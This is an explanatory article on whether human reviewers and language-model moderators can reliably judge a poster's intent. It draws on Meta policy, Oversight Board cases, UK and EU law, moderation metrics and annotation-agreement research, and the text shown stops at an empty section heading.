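# Can AI moderators reliably judge a poster's intent?

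## Moderation rules that depend on why someone posted

Content moderators decide which posts may stay on a website or app, and what happens to the people who posted the rest. Companies such as Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, use paid reviewers and software. On Reddit, a site made up of many separate forums, volunteers do much of the work. All of them follow written rules, many of which depend on the poster's purpose. For example, a forum may ban trolling, and a platform may ban slurs but let people repeat one to condemn it. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now apply such a rule to a post within seconds, so platforms have a practical reason to find out how well these models judge purpose.

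Suppose three people post the same sentence in a town's online forum: "Why do immigrants get housing before we do?" A woman who has spent six years on a waiting list wants to know how the council allocates flats. A man with no interest in housing posts it because he enjoys the argument it starts. A housing officer posts it because a resident shouted it at her, and she plans to rebut it in her next comment. If the forum bans all posts about immigration, a moderator removes all three without needing to know anything about the posters. If the forum bans posting to provoke, only the man has broken the rule, but the moderator can't tell that from the sentence alone.

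The ban on immigration posts is a content rule, because a moderator can apply it from what the post says or shows, regardless of who posted it or why. The ban on provocation is an intent rule, because applying it depends on the poster's purpose or state of mind. Content rules still need some judgment (is a post about rents in a border town "about immigration"?), but all the evidence is in the post. However, they silence the woman on the waiting list and the housing officer along with the troll. An intent rule can spare both women, but only if the moderator guesses their intent correctly.

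### Intent, motive and purpose

In everyday speech, people use purpose, motive and intent interchangeably. A purpose is the result a person is trying to bring about, and a motive is the reason for wanting it. The man in the forum might be bored, nursing a grudge or paid by a campaign, but in each case his purpose would be to start a row. Intent is the broadest term, and lawyers often use it to cover more than purpose. *The Unappreciated Role of Intent in Algorithmic Moderation of Social Media Content* (Wang, Koneru and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research on detecting online abuse, borrows a distinction from legal writing between purpose, a conscious desire for some outcome, and knowledge, where someone is aware that the outcome will probably follow and does not care. A student who reposts a cruel joke about a classmate to get laughs, knowing that she will see it, has the knowledge but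 not the purpose. A moderator would have to let him off under a rule against posting "in order to humiliate", but could penalise him under a rule against "knowingly humiliating" someone.

It can also be unclear whose intent counts. Wang and colleagues point out that one person may create a piece of content, another may post it and a third may share it, each with or without intending harm. The resident who shouted the sentence at the housing officer meant it, but the officer posted it to respond to it.

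Rules about intent often use four terms. Trolling is posting to upset people or derail a conversation, for amusement or attention, usually while pretending to be sincere. Bad faith is broader and covers anyone who joins a discussion while hiding that they do not share its aims, such as a company's employee who poses as a satisfied customer. Provocation is trying to draw an angry reaction, and it can be sincere, as when a campaigner provokes people with a view she holds. Brigading is when members of one group arrange to flood another group's forum with posts, votes or complaints. Each post can look harmless on its own, so moderators have to look for signs of coordination in the timing of the activity and the accounts involved.

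Moderators care about these distinctions partly because they respond differently to different people. *The Challenge In Content Moderation And Politics*, a 2021 opinion piece on the technology blog Techdirt, gives the example of explaining to users which rule they broke. The explanation can help a sincere user do better next time, but a bad-faith user searches it for loopholes and comes back. Techdirt concedes that moderators often struggle to tell a bad-faith user from one who is just ignorant or confused, and that dismissing confused people as trolls does real damage. The piece offers no data on how often that happens.

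### The path from filter to appeal

An Instagram case described in the Oversight Board's 2025 decision *Poem About Political Protest in Argentina* shows the usual stages. Meta set up the Board to hear appeals against its moderation, and the Board's rulings on individual posts bind the company. In January 2025, a user in Argentina posted a poem as a carousel, a set of eight images that readers swipe through. The poem attacked President Javier Milei's government and the apathy of people who would not protest against it. The second image contained two slurs, one for gay men and one for trans women.

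No user reported the poem. Meta's software flagged the second image and sent it to a human reviewer, who could not see the other seven. The reviewer decided that the image broke the rule on hateful conduct. Meta removed it and gave the user's account a strike, which counts towards later penalties. The user appealed, and another reviewer upheld the removal. The user then went to the Board. After the Board picked the case, Meta's policy staff read all eight images, restored the missing one and withdrew the strike. The software had not flagged the fourth image, which repeated one of the slurs.

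The post went through detection, decision, penalty and appeal, and the people and software at each stage had different information. The filter had words, and the reviewer had a fragment of a poem. The user could explain what the poem was for only on appeal, and by then had an obvious interest in describing it favourably. Platforms often summarise appeals with an overturn rate, the share of appealed decisions that they reverse. If users appeal 200 removals and the platform restores 50 of the posts, the rate is 25%. In volunteer-run forums, another moderator may also reverse a decision. A post is a disputed case if at least two moderators took opposite actions on it.

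The European Union's Digital Services Act requires much of this path. Under the final text, which the Council of the EU published in 2022, anyone can notify a hosting service of content they consider illegal. A service that removes a post must give the poster a specific statement of reasons, including whether it used automated means to decide. All but the smallest online platforms must accept complaints for at least six months and may not decide them solely by automated means. A language model can therefore make the initial decision alone, but qualified staff must supervise the answer to a complaint.

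### How a language model moderates

A language-model moderator is a large language model that receives a rule and a post and judges whether the post breaks the rule. The operator writes a prompt, a passage of text that contains the rule, the post, and a request for an answer such as "approve" or "remove". The prompt may also include definitions, a few worked examples, or the comments that came before the post. Some operators also ask for a reason or a degree of confidence. The model generates its answer from patterns it learned in training. The operator can let software act on the answer directly or pass it to a human moderator.

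Engineers trained older moderation classifiers on thousands of posts that people had already sorted into categories such as "toxic" and "not toxic". Each classifier could do only that one sorting job, so a new rule required new labelled posts. With a language model, changing the rule can be as simple as editing a paragraph. ToxicBERT, a well-known classifier of the older type, flagged as a threat a sentence whose speaker figuratively vows to kill someone over dirty dishes. *The unappreciated role of intent in algorithmic moderation of abusive content*, the 2025 version of the survey by Wang and colleagues, gives this example. The survey, published in a Harvard journal, also recommends that operators add a user's past interactions to the prompt, since short texts alone give too little evidence of intent.

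A model cannot use information that the operator leaves out of the prompt. Given only the second image of the Argentine poem, a model would have been no better placed than the reviewer. The Oversight Board noted that Meta already uses language models for some enforcement tasks, and similarly wrote that such tools should take in signals from a post as a whole.

### Intent in the rules of platforms and forums

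Meta's *Hateful conduct*, in its May 2026 wording, makes exceptions for people who use slurs or repeat someone else's hateful speech to condemn or report on it, and for people who use slurs about themselves or in an empowering way. These exceptions apply only "where the speaker's intention is clear", and Meta may remove the post if it is unclear. In December 2024, the policy required users to "clearly indicate their intent". The newer wording no longer mentions that requirement, so a post might in principle qualify because its purpose is obvious from the circumstances. Under both versions, an honest poster may lose the post if a reviewer cannot tell what its purpose was.

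Meta applies a content rule to slurs in advertisements. The advertising version of its *Hateful Conduct* policy bars advertisers from using slurs "in any context", even contexts in which ordinary users may use them. A reviewer therefore doesn't have to consider the speaker when a reclaimed slur appears in an advertisement, as they would for an ordinary post.

Other platforms' rules also referred to intent when the survey *The unappreciated role of intent in algorithmic moderation of abusive content* collected them in May 2024. X defined hateful entities as those that had "systematically and intentionally" promoted hateful conduct. That test applies to organisations with a record, which gives a moderator far more evidence than a single post does. Instagram's guidelines said that it might allow hate speech that someone shared to challenge it, and asked such users to express their intent clearly.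 TikTok's definition covered content that "intends to or does attack" people on the basis of protected attributes, so a moderator can remove a post that does attack a group without settling what the poster wanted, and needs to consider intent only when the post does not.

Volunteer communities go further. On the Reddit forum r/changemyview, people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. The rules require the poster to be open to changing their view, which is purely a requirement about state of mind. A sincere but stubborn poster and one who came to preach can write the same opening post and give the same replies for hours. Moderators have to judge the difference themselves, because commenters may not accuse others of arguing in bad faith, presumably since threads go off topic when people trade accusations about motive.

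### How far Meta's reviewers infer intent

Even when a policy makes an exception for clear intent, a reviewer with a long queue may not apply it. Several Oversight Board decisions include Meta's account of how its reviewers handle intent. In a 2022 decision about its policy on dangerous individuals and organisations, Meta told the Board that it preferred reviewers not to infer intent, because this reduced subjectivity and bias and kept the policies workable at scale. Where intent was ambiguous, the default was removal. Two reviewers had wrongly removed the post in question, and Meta could not explain why, because reviewers had to classify the post but did not have to record their reasons. The missing reasons affect research as well as appeals, since a log of such removals contains what reviewers did and almost nothing about what they thought the poster meant.

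Meta objected more bluntly to judging intent in the case behind the Oversight Board's *Violence against women* (2023), after it had removed two Swedish posts that condemned violence against women. "Divining intent for hate speech," it argued, "invites subjectivity, bias, and inequitable enforcement." Two years later, in the Argentine poem case, the Board asked how this fitted with a slur rule that now depended on clear intent. Meta saw no discrepancy. It said that it does not ask reviewers to infer intent, but that they may consider it "when it is clear on the face of the content", such as when a post states "I denounce the use of" the slur.

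Requiring a declaration of intent comes close to turning an intent rule back into a content rule, because the reviewer decides by checking whether the declaration is there. Meta has a point about consistency, since two reviewers looking for a sentence will agree far more often than two guessing at a stranger's purpose. But the test misses everyone who makes their purpose plain in some other way, and a troll can pass it by typing the expected words. The Oversight Board concentrated on the people the test misses. It found the poet's intent clear, though the poet expressed it through artistic language and references to Argentine politics, and it was not convinced that reviewers had adequate authority to consider intent in practice. In its view, Meta should rely on human reviewers' ability to interpret posts, give them guidance on context, and make sure they know the local language and politics.

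The poem also shows that people can agree on a verdict without agreeing about intent. According to Meta's policy staff, the author used the slurs to condemn Milei's government by echoing anti-LGBTQ rhetoric. The Board called that a possible interpretation but thought the poem also targeted people's indifference. It read the slurs as typifying self-described allies who feel free to use such words but will not march. The user said they wanted to inspire conversations about "collective accountability and human rights". The exception permits the poem under all three accounts and doesn't require deciding which is right. A study that recorded only the final decision would count Meta and the Board as agreeing.

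Similar removals have continued. In April 2026, Meta's *Post Honoring Lesbian Relationships* (2026) described another carousel, this one from Brazil, that the company had removed at first review although its author used a slur for lesbians in a reclaimed, positive way. In June, the Oversight Board's *Slurs in Positive Context* (2026) covered five posts from five countries. A Greek drag queen and a Turkish speaker in Berlin had each used a slur about themselves. A man in Ecuador had greeted a friend as "my cholo", a word historically used to insult indigenous and mestizo people. The other two posts were an American rap battle and an Indian video about a Dalit revolutionary whose name includes a caste term. Meta had removed all five, and Meta's own *Slurs in Positive Context* (2026) acknowledged that each removal was an error.

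One of the posts was restored because Meta decided that "cholo" was best read as friendly, since people in Ecuador often use it as an endearment. Meta inferred the man's purpose from local custom. The inference is probably correct, but a human or AI reviewer who knew only that the word was on a list of slurs could not have made it. Only one of the five posts was in English. However, the Oversight Board selects its cases, so they don't show how often Meta gets such posts wrong. In 2024 the Board recommended that Meta publish audits of its accuracy in a form that allows comparison across languages, but by June 2026 it was still waiting for the data.

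### State of mind in British and European law

Platforms choose their own rules, but section 192 of the United Kingdom's Online Safety Act 2023 also requires them to infer states of mind when judging whether a post is illegal. A provider must treat a post as illegal if it has "reasonable grounds to infer" that every element of an offence is present, "including mental elements", and no reasonable grounds to infer that a defence might succeed. It must use all relevant information that is reasonably available to it, which depends partly on its size and on whether people or automated systems make the judgment. If a bot produced the post, the provider considers the mental state of the person presumed to control the bot.

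The *Illegal Content Judgements Guidance* (2026) from Ofcom, the British communications regulator, explains how providers should judge whether content is illegal. It notes that almost all the priority offences under the Act have a mental element, usually intent, recklessness, dishonesty or knowledge. The test for recklessness varies within the UK. In England, Wales and Northern Ireland, it is usually whether the poster saw the risk and went ahead anyway. In Scotland, it is usually whether a reasonable person would have seen the risk, which a moderator can answer without judging what the poster was thinking.

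Ofcom says that in some cases providers will probably never reach "firm conclusions" about what a poster had in mind. They need only a reasonable inference from the information they have, not proof to the criminal standard. Context can rule out that inference, as when friends exchange a threat as a joke. Each repost counts as new content, and the provider must consider the state of mind of the person who reposted it, so it would not attribute the quoted man's hostility to the housing officer. Ofcom also warns that some complaints are malicious, made to stop a rival or a popular account from posting, so a provider may have to consider the complainant's intentions as well as the poster's.

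Providers have several lawful ways to avoid judging intent. A service whose own terms ban more than the law does can comply by enforcing those terms, without judging whether a post is illegal. Ofcom asks such services to consider the effect on users' freedom of expression, but it cannot compel them to carry lawful posts. A provider that finds intent hard to judge therefore has some incentive to write a broad content rule. For certain offences, the guidance itself makes intent less important. When someone livestreams what looks like a terrorist attack, providers will rarely have time to assess the attacker's motives, and Ofcom expects them to rely on public order offences instead. The offence of "epilepsy trolling" covers anyone who sends a flashing image when they intended, or could reasonably have foreseen, that a person with epilepsy would see it.

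European legislators gave intent a smaller role. Under Article 23 of the Digital Services Act, in the Council of the EU text, platforms must, after a warning, suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content and stop processing complaints from people who frequently send manifestly unfounded ones. To decide whether someone has misused the service, a platform must consider at least the number of offending items, their share of everything the person posted or reported, the gravity of the misuse and its consequences, and the person's intention "where it is possible to identify it". Platforms consider intent here when deciding on a penalty, and if they cannot identify it, they can still decide based on the other three factors, which they can document from their own records.

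Doubt about intent therefore leads to different results under the three regimes. Under Meta's slur rule, it counts against the poster. Under Article 23, it removes one factor from the assessment. Under section 192, the result depends on how strong the doubt is. If a provider has no reasonable grounds to infer the mental element, it has no illegal post to remove. On a literal reading, though, a plausible innocent explanation does not clear a post if there are still reasonable grounds to infer the mental element. A language-model moderator that is equally unsure about the same post under each regime ought to give three different answers, and the operator has to write that into the prompt.

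### Measuring a moderator

Researchers score human and machine moderators by comparing their decisions with answers treated as correct. For example, a moderator might review 1,000 posts, 100 of which break a rule, and decide as follows.

| | Post breaks the rule | Post is acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Moderator removes it | 80 | 40 |
| Moderator approves it | 20 | 860 |

The false positive rate is the share of acceptable posts that the moderator wrongly flags, 40 of 900, or 4.4%. Precision is the share of removals that were correct, 80 of 120, or 67%. Recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that the moderator caught, 80 of 100, or 80%. Precision can be poor even when the false positive rate is low, because acceptable posts usually far outnumber rule-breaking ones. If only one post in a hundred broke the rule, about 85% of removals by a moderator with the same recall and false positive rate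 would be wrong.

Plain accuracy misleads for the same reason. A moderator who approved all 1,000 posts would be right 90% of the time but would miss every post that should be removed. Macro-F1 corrects for this by averaging the F1 scores for the two classes, "remove" and "approve", with equal weight. An F1 score combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1, and falls sharply if either is low. The moderator in the table gets 0.73 for "remove" and 0.97 for "approve", so its macro-F1 is 0.85. The moderator who approves everything gets 0 and 0.95, which averages to 0.47.

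The set of correct answers often comes from annotators, people who label posts for a dataset. Researchers check how well annotators agree, but raw agreement can be misleadingly high because some labels match by chance. Suppose two annotators each call 20 posts out of 100 "trolling" and give the same label to 84 of the 100. If they had assigned labels at random in those proportions, they would still have matched on about 68. Cohen's kappa, a measure of chance-corrected agreement, divides the 16 matches above chance by the 32 that were possible, which gives 0.5. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce. Krippendorff's alpha is based on the same idea and also comes to 0.5 here, but it can handle more than two annotators and missing labels.

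All of these measures depend on a reference label, the answer that a study treats as correct. Anyone can check the label for a rule against posting phone numbers by looking at the post, but nobody can check a label for intent that way, so researchers have to choose a substitute. They can ask annotators why the man in the forum posted his sentence about housing, which gives perceived intent, the purpose that readers attribute to him. They can ask the man himself, which gives his stated intent and may be a lie. They can run an experiment in which they tell a participant or a program to play the troll. The researchers know this assigned intent because they chose it, but a person who follows instructions may not write as a real troll would. Or they can use the moderator's final decision on the post. A model that scores 0.85 against the majority of annotators has learned how readers interpret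 such posts, and if those readers mistook the woman on the waiting list for a troll, the model is scored as correct when it makes the same mistake.

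## Whether a post's text can show what the poster meant

A moderator who takes the woman on the waiting list for a troll may simply have read carelessly. But perhaps nothing in her sentence separates her from the man who posts it for sport, in which case the most careful reader in the world would do no better. Wang and colleagues lean towards this view when they write that intent "is not a feature of content itself". Written out in steps, the argument is:

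1. Intent is a state of mind, so it is not in the text.
2. People with different purposes post the same words.
3. A skilled troll can write whatever a sincere person would write.
4. The moderator has only the text.
5. Therefore, the moderator cannot tell what the poster meant.

If the argument works, it applies to people as much as to language models, and building a more capable model won't help.

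### Testing the premises

Wang and colleagues support the claim that intent is a state of mind by quoting the law professor Brett Frischmann and the philosopher Evan Selinger, who describe an intention as "part belief, part desire, and part value". The man in the forum believes that his question will start a row, wants a row, and thinks a row worth having. The housing officer may well share his belief, since she knows her neighbours, but she has a different desire. A post's text usually shows more about what the poster believes than about what they want. Anyone who posts a notorious slur presumably knows that it offends, whatever they hope to achieve, so a moderator can judge what the poster knew with less guesswork than what they wanted.

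Some philosophers reject the view that intention is a mental state that explains what people do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a "deep opposition" between them and those who accept it. The dispute has limited bearing on whether a post's text can show what the poster meant. If intention lies in the pattern of someone's actions, one post is still a small part of that pattern. If intention is a mental state, the text can still be evidence of it.

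Some posts reveal much more about the poster's intent than others. People with different purposes do post the same words, but mostly when the post is short. The housing question has only eight words. If the woman added three paragraphs about her place on the list, the flat she narrowly missed and the officer who took her call, few trolls would write the same post, because inventing those details takes work.

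Chang, Cheng and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2020), in *Don't Let Me Be Misunderstood*, asked Facebook users what they had been trying to do when they started a conversation, then trained a classifier on about 5,000 of the answers to predict the goal from the comment alone. Its score was how often it would rank a random comment with a given goal above a random comment without it, so guessing would score 0.5. The classifier scored 0.82 for seeking facts, 0.75 for sharing an opinion, 0.72 for seeking opinions and 0.68 for sharing facts. The text was clearly evidence of intent, but not proof. A current model might score higher, but these scores measure agreement with what people said they intended. The users had little reason to lie about such innocent goals, whereas a troll has good reason to lie.

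How well trolls can imitate sincere posters is harder to establish, because the best imitators are never identified as trolls. Hardaker (2010), in *Trolling in asynchronous computer-mediated communication*, studied how members of an online horse-riding group talked about trolls. One common trick was to pose as a new owner and ask an implausibly naive question about a suffering animal. Members knew the trick well enough to parody it, yet they often answered such questions in case a real horse needed help. One member told a suspected troll that, if they were sincere, X-rays weren't that expensive. Members often needed several posts to decide whether someone was a troll, and Hardaker infers that a sophisticated troll might never be caught. Her evidence is how members perceived posters' intent, so nobody knows how many of the suspects were really worried owners.

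Unlike a sincere poster, a troll has to provoke someone, and a perfect imitation of a dull post about hay would get no reaction. The best cover is an inflammatory question that some people ask sincerely, such as the one the woman on the waiting list asked.

### What one sentence can tell

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how far such a question should move a moderator. Suppose that 5% of the forum's posters are trolls, and that a troll is three times as likely as a sincere poster to write the housing question. Out of 1,000 posters, 50 are trolls and 950 are sincere. If 6% of the trolls and 2% of the sincere posters write the question, it comes from 3 trolls and 19 sincere people. The chance that any one of its authors is a troll is 3 in 22, or about 14%. In terms of odds, the calculation is:

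odds before reading (1 to 19) × likelihood ratio (3) = odds after reading (3 to 19)

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely a troll is to write these words than a sincere poster is. A more capable reader may estimate it better, for instance by noticing that "before we do" is more typical of trolls than "before me". But once the estimate is right for the exact wording, the text provides no more evidence of what the poster meant. The best possible reader would give each of the 22 authors a 14% chance of being a troll, treat them all as sincere, and be wrong about three of them without being able to tell which.

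Suppose a moderator starts with a 5% estimate that a post's author is a troll. For the text to raise that estimate to 50%, a troll would have to be 19 times as likely as a sincere poster to write it. Raising the estimate to 90% would require a likelihood ratio of 171. If trolls copied sincere posters perfectly, the ratio would be 1 and the estimate would stay at 5%. Trolls can also lower the ratio once they learn which phrases give them away.

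The answer depends just as heavily on who else posts in the forum. If a rival group floods it until half the people posting about housing are trolls, the same question has a 75% chance of coming from a troll. A moderator would then have good statistical grounds to remove the post by the woman on the waiting list because of what other people are doing, even though her wording is the same.

### A million comments

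When trolling is rare, most flags can be wrong even if the false positive rate is low. If 1% of 1,000,000 comments are trolling, a moderator with 80% recall and a 5% false positive rate flags 8,000 trolling comments and 49,500 sincere ones. These flags are still far stronger evidence than the housing question was, since the moderator is 16 times as likely to flag a trolling comment as a sincere one. For even half of the flags to be correct at the same recall, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.8%.

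People could check the flags, which would take about 960 hours for 57,500 flags at a minute each. How much this helps depends on what the checkers can see. Suppose they have the thread and the account's history, so their mistakes are independent of the first moderator's. If, like the first moderator, they are right about 80% of the posts that should be flagged and wrongly flag 5% of the rest, they would confirm 6,400 correct flags and 2,475 wrong ones, so 72% of the remaining flags would be right. If they read only the text the first moderator read and are misled by the same phrases, they could confirm nearly all 57,500.

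### Evidence from outside the post

Whoever designs the system chooses whether the moderator sees only the post's text. Platforms hold a good deal of other evidence, and the easiest to use is the rest of the thread. The housing question reads differently under a council notice about allocations than in a discussion of a lost cat.

Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, showed that language models can pick up this kind of context. Kwon wrote pairs of messages that ended in identical words about a finished birdhouse. In one, the sender began by admitting to being proud of it, and in the other by asking for blunt criticism. A simple classifier that used the internal activity of a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B, distinguished the two purposes every time, even with opening phrases absent from its training data. When the openings only hinted at the purpose, by mentioning a birthday present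 or a portfolio, accuracy was still 87% to 95% across six models. However, only 65% of Qwen's replies to the proud senders left out unrequested feedback, so a model's internal activity can reflect a purpose that its replies do not follow. Kwon assigned the senders' intent, and none of them was hiding it.

Reading the thread doesn't always help show what a poster meant. When Chang and colleagues gave their classifier the first reply as well as the comment, its score for opinion sharing rose from 0.75 to 0.78, and the other scores changed by at most 0.01. Still, reading a public thread intrudes little on privacy, and the main drawback is the time it takes.

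A posting history can reveal more about intent than a single post, because weak evidence accumulates. If someone writes five posts that a troll is each three times as likely to write as a sincere poster, and the posts are independent, the combined likelihood ratio is 243 and the chance that the person is a troll rises from 5% to 93%. But one person's posts are rarely independent. A woman with a grievance about housing will ask about it repeatedly, and a moderator who has read her first post will learn little from her fifth.

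People are also poor at reading histories. In *The Spot the Troll Quiz game increases accuracy*, Lees, Banas and colleagues (2023) showed 2,847 Americans the profiles of eight Twitter accounts, four belonging to real people and four run by Russian, Iranian or Venezuelan influence operations. Participants judged an average of 3.82 accounts correctly, or 4.25 if they had first taken a quiz that taught the warning signs. The trained group caught more trolls (2.62 of four, against 1.97) but recognised fewer real people (1.61 of four, against 1.85). The study also reports the number of trolls caught minus the number of real people called trolls. This implies that participants, trained or not, were only about 1.3 times as likely to call a troll a troll as they were to call a real person one. A verdict of "troll" would therefore raise a 5% probability that an account is a troll to less than 7%.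 Moderators could do better against casual trolls, because these participants were amateurs judging professional impostors, and platform staff can also see data such as login records.

Reading a poster's history intrudes on privacy more than reading the thread does. Someone who asks about housing in one forum may have written about an illness or a violent partner in another, and a moderator who searches for signs of trolling will read that too. Newcomers have no history, so they look like people who have just opened an account to cause trouble. *The unappreciated role of intent in algorithmic moderation of abusive content* lists privacy, fatigue and difficulty of scaling among the drawbacks of giving annotators more context.

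The relationship between the poster and the target can reverse a post's meaning. Friends trade insults to show they are close, but a stranger who uses the same words is probably attacking. To tell friends from strangers, a platform may need to look at who follows, blocks and messages whom, and some of the most useful evidence is in private messages.

A moderator can also ask posters what they meant. *Moderation by Interrogation* (2026) describes a program that questions suspicious accounts. A bare denial is almost no evidence, because trolls and sincere people both deny trolling. As Hardaker points out, nobody can prove their own sincerity. She found only one person who openly admitted to trolling, and suspected that even this person might have been saving face after criticism. Details are more useful, because the woman can explain how the council ranks applicants, while the man would have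 to look it up. But answering takes effort, and some innocent people will ignore the question or resent it.

### Purposes that people want recognised

People judge each other's intentions all day and mostly do it well enough. A guest who says "it's cold in here" wants the window shut, and the host shuts it. The philosopher Paul Grice built a theory of meaning on such cases. He held that to mean something is to intend to produce an effect in the listener partly by getting them to recognise that intention. Speech-act theorists, who study what people do by speaking, such as promising and warning, argue similarly that a warning nobody could recognise as a warning has failed. If Grice and these theorists are right, people routinely choose their words to make their intentions visible, and it is odd to say that text can't show what someone meant.

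For some intent rules, a post's text can be good evidence of what the poster meant. Someone who quotes a slur to condemn it normally wants readers to see the condemnation, so they have a reason to make it clear. Strangers can still misread such a poster. Oprea and Magdy (2019), in *iSarcasm*, asked Twitter users to supply their own sarcastic and sincere tweets, then asked outsiders to tell them apart. The outsiders' F-score was only 0.616. The Twitter users had presumably written for followers who knew them.

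The reply doesn't work for trolling. Hardaker contrasts trolling with ordinary rudeness, which succeeds only if the victim realises that the speaker meant to offend, whereas a troll usually succeeds only if the victim doesn't realise this. The troll words his post to read as a sincere question, so a reader who takes it as one has understood it the way he wanted. People who hint fall in between. *CEI* (2026), a test of how language models handle implied meaning, notes that the psychologist Steven Pinker and colleagues argued that indirect speech lets speakers keep plausible deniability. Someone who hints at a threat wants the target to recognise it and the moderator to be unsure.

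### Subjective and objective tests

Courts routinely infer intent, but they have more evidence than a moderator that scans every comment. A jury can infer without a confession that a man found in someone else's house at night with a crowbar intended to commit a crime. It can consider his conduct as well as his words, and it has days to hear evidence. Police and prosecutors have also already picked him out from the general population. The moderator has none of these advantages, and a much smaller share of the people it judges will have meant harm.

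Judges can also avoid asking what was actually in a person's mind (a subjective test) by asking how a reasonable observer would have understood the person (an objective test). *Contract as Exchange*, an article in the California Law Review, explains that in contract law it matters only whether one party could reasonably think that the other meant to agree. One reason for the rule is distrust of a party's "self-serving post-hoc account" of what he meant, as a law professor puts it on the law blog profhoffman. Platforms have the same reason to be wary of what users write in appeals.

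In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the US Supreme Court considered whether an objective test is enough to punish threats. Over two years, Billy Counterman sent hundreds of Facebook messages to Coles Whalen, a musician who never replied. She blocked him repeatedly, but he made new accounts. Some messages were openly hostile, but others, such as "Staying in cyber life is going to kill you", could pass for a clumsy joke if read alone. Whalen feared for her life and cancelled performances. A jury convicted Counterman of stalking, and the Colorado courts upheld the conviction because a reasonable person would have seen his messages as threats.

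The Supreme Court set that judgment aside. Writing for the majority, Justice Elena Kagan kept an objective test for whether words are a threat, based on what they convey to the person who receives them. But she held that the state must also prove something about the speaker's state of mind. According to SCOTUSblog's summary, she reasoned that a purely objective test would lead people to hold back harmless speech for fear of being misunderstood. She accepted that some people who make real threats would escape conviction because the state could not prove what they were thinking.

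The state need only prove that the speaker was reckless, meaning he knew others could take his words as threats. It does not have to prove that he wanted to frighten anyone. His conduct often shows whether he knew this. A man who opens a new account each time a woman blocks him has ample notice that she doesn't want his messages, though a court would still have to decide whether he knew they sounded threatening.

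Justice Amy Coney Barrett dissented, arguing that an objective test was sufficient because a threat's harm and value don't depend on what the speaker intended. Her argument is stronger for moderation than for criminal law, because the First Amendment restrains governments rather than companies, and wrongly removing a post is less serious than wrongly imprisoning someone. A platform could replace "no posting to provoke" with "no posts that a reasonable member would take as provocation", and a language model could apply that rule without guessing at anyone's motive. Under that rule, however, the woman on the waiting list may lose her post even if the moderator is certain that she is sincere.

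An objective test also requires the moderator to look beyond the text, because Barrett's reasonable listener knows the full factual context. In April 2026, prosecutors charged former FBI director James Comey with threatening the president (Department of Justice, *Federal Grand Jury Indicts Former FBI Director James Comey*, 2026). He had posted a photo of seashells that formed the digits "8647". Donald Trump is the 47th president, and "eighty-six" is slang for throwing someone out, though some people use it to mean killing. *Comey says seashells post was political speech, not a threat* (Richer and Tucker, 2026) reported that he asked a judge in July to dismiss the charges. A commentary on the legal affairs site Lawfare noted that prosecutors had to show both that a reasonable observer would see the post as a threat and that Comey himself did, and that the offences charged required more than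 recklessness.

Another federal judge had considered a flag with the same four digits at a demonstration for Trump's impeachment. On 1 June he found that, on the evidence so far, the flag was protected speech and not a true threat, according to *Numbers, Seashells, and Social Media*, an article from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. The demonstration gave the digits on the flag a peaceful meaning, but a moderator who saw only "8647" would have had to treat the flag and the photo alike.

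### How much of the argument survives

A post's text alone can show only so much about what the poster meant. For any given wording, the limit depends on how many people with each purpose would write it, and it is the same for a volunteer, a paid reviewer and a language model. People who claim that nobody can tell what a poster meant overstate this limit. They treat anything short of certainty as ignorance, although juries do not reach certainty and Ofcom does not require it of British platforms, and they assume that moderators have no evidence except the words.

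A post's text can show intent fairly well when posters want readers to recognise their purpose, as most people do when they quote a slur to condemn it. It can show much less when a post is short and its author gains from being misread, so text alone supports an exception for condemnation much better than a ban on bad faith. A language-model moderator that assigns a 95% probability to the housing question coming from a troll is overconfident, even when a troll did write it.

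## How far people agree about a poster's intent

Researchers who test whether a model can judge intent usually compare its answers with annotators' labels, because strangers will read posts for a few cents each, whereas posters are hard to find and may not answer honestly. These labels record perceived intent, so the meaning of a good score depends on how far the annotators agree with one another and whether they agree with the poster.

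### How a labelling study works

A labelling study usually starts with a search for posts likely to contain the behaviour being studied, since a random sample would contain very little trolling. The researchers write definitions, train or test the annotators, and have several of them label each post separately. They then measure how far the annotators agree and combine the labels for each post into one, usually by majority vote. Engineers can train a model on some of these labels and test it on the rest.

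Suppose half the posts in a dataset are trolling, and each of three annotators judges 80% of posts correctly, with independent mistakes. Any two of them would agree on 68% of posts, which gives a kappa of 0.36. The majority would be right about 90% of the time. A model that always identified the poster's intent correctly would score only about 90% against the majority, while a model that reproduced the annotators' mistakes could score 100%.

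Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the agreement measure alpha, recommended a minimum of 0.80, or 0.66 where some uncertainty does no harm. *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations* (2017) cites these thresholds and reports much lower agreement. Its 56 participants, 25 of whom had a definition of hate speech, judged posts about the European refugee crisis. Alpha was between 0.18 and 0.29 for every group and question.

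### What annotators learn about the poster

Annotators often have little information to help them judge intent. In *The unappreciated role of intent in algorithmic moderation of abusive content*, Wang and colleagues read the documentation of 42 datasets of online abuse. Twenty mentioned intent in the annotation guidelines, 15 gave annotators some context, such as the conversation or details of the account, and 14 asked them who the target was. Only three datasets did all of these things.

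The figure of 20 is generous, because a dataset counted if its instructions or definitions used the word "intent" anywhere, even if annotators didn't have to answer a question about it. But papers often describe their instructions briefly, so some annotators may have had more guidance than the papers show. For 27 of the 42 datasets, Wang and colleagues found no sign that annotators saw anything beyond the post. *Session-based Cyberbullying Detection in Social Media* (2022), a survey of bullying research, warns that untrained crowd workers may rely on offensive words instead of asking whether someone is bullying. A model trained on those workers' labels would learn to rely on offensive words too.

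According to Wang and colleagues, annotators need context to judge intent accurately, but providing it may lower agreement because people with different backgrounds may interpret it differently. They add that annotators sometimes disagree because they lack context, in which case more of it should raise agreement. Their survey has no experiment in which people label the same posts with and without the thread, so it doesn't show which effect is larger. Research teams that want to publish a high kappa also have an incentive to show annotators less context, which may raise agreement because two people who see only a slur can at least agree that it is a slur.

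### Intent labels beside content labels

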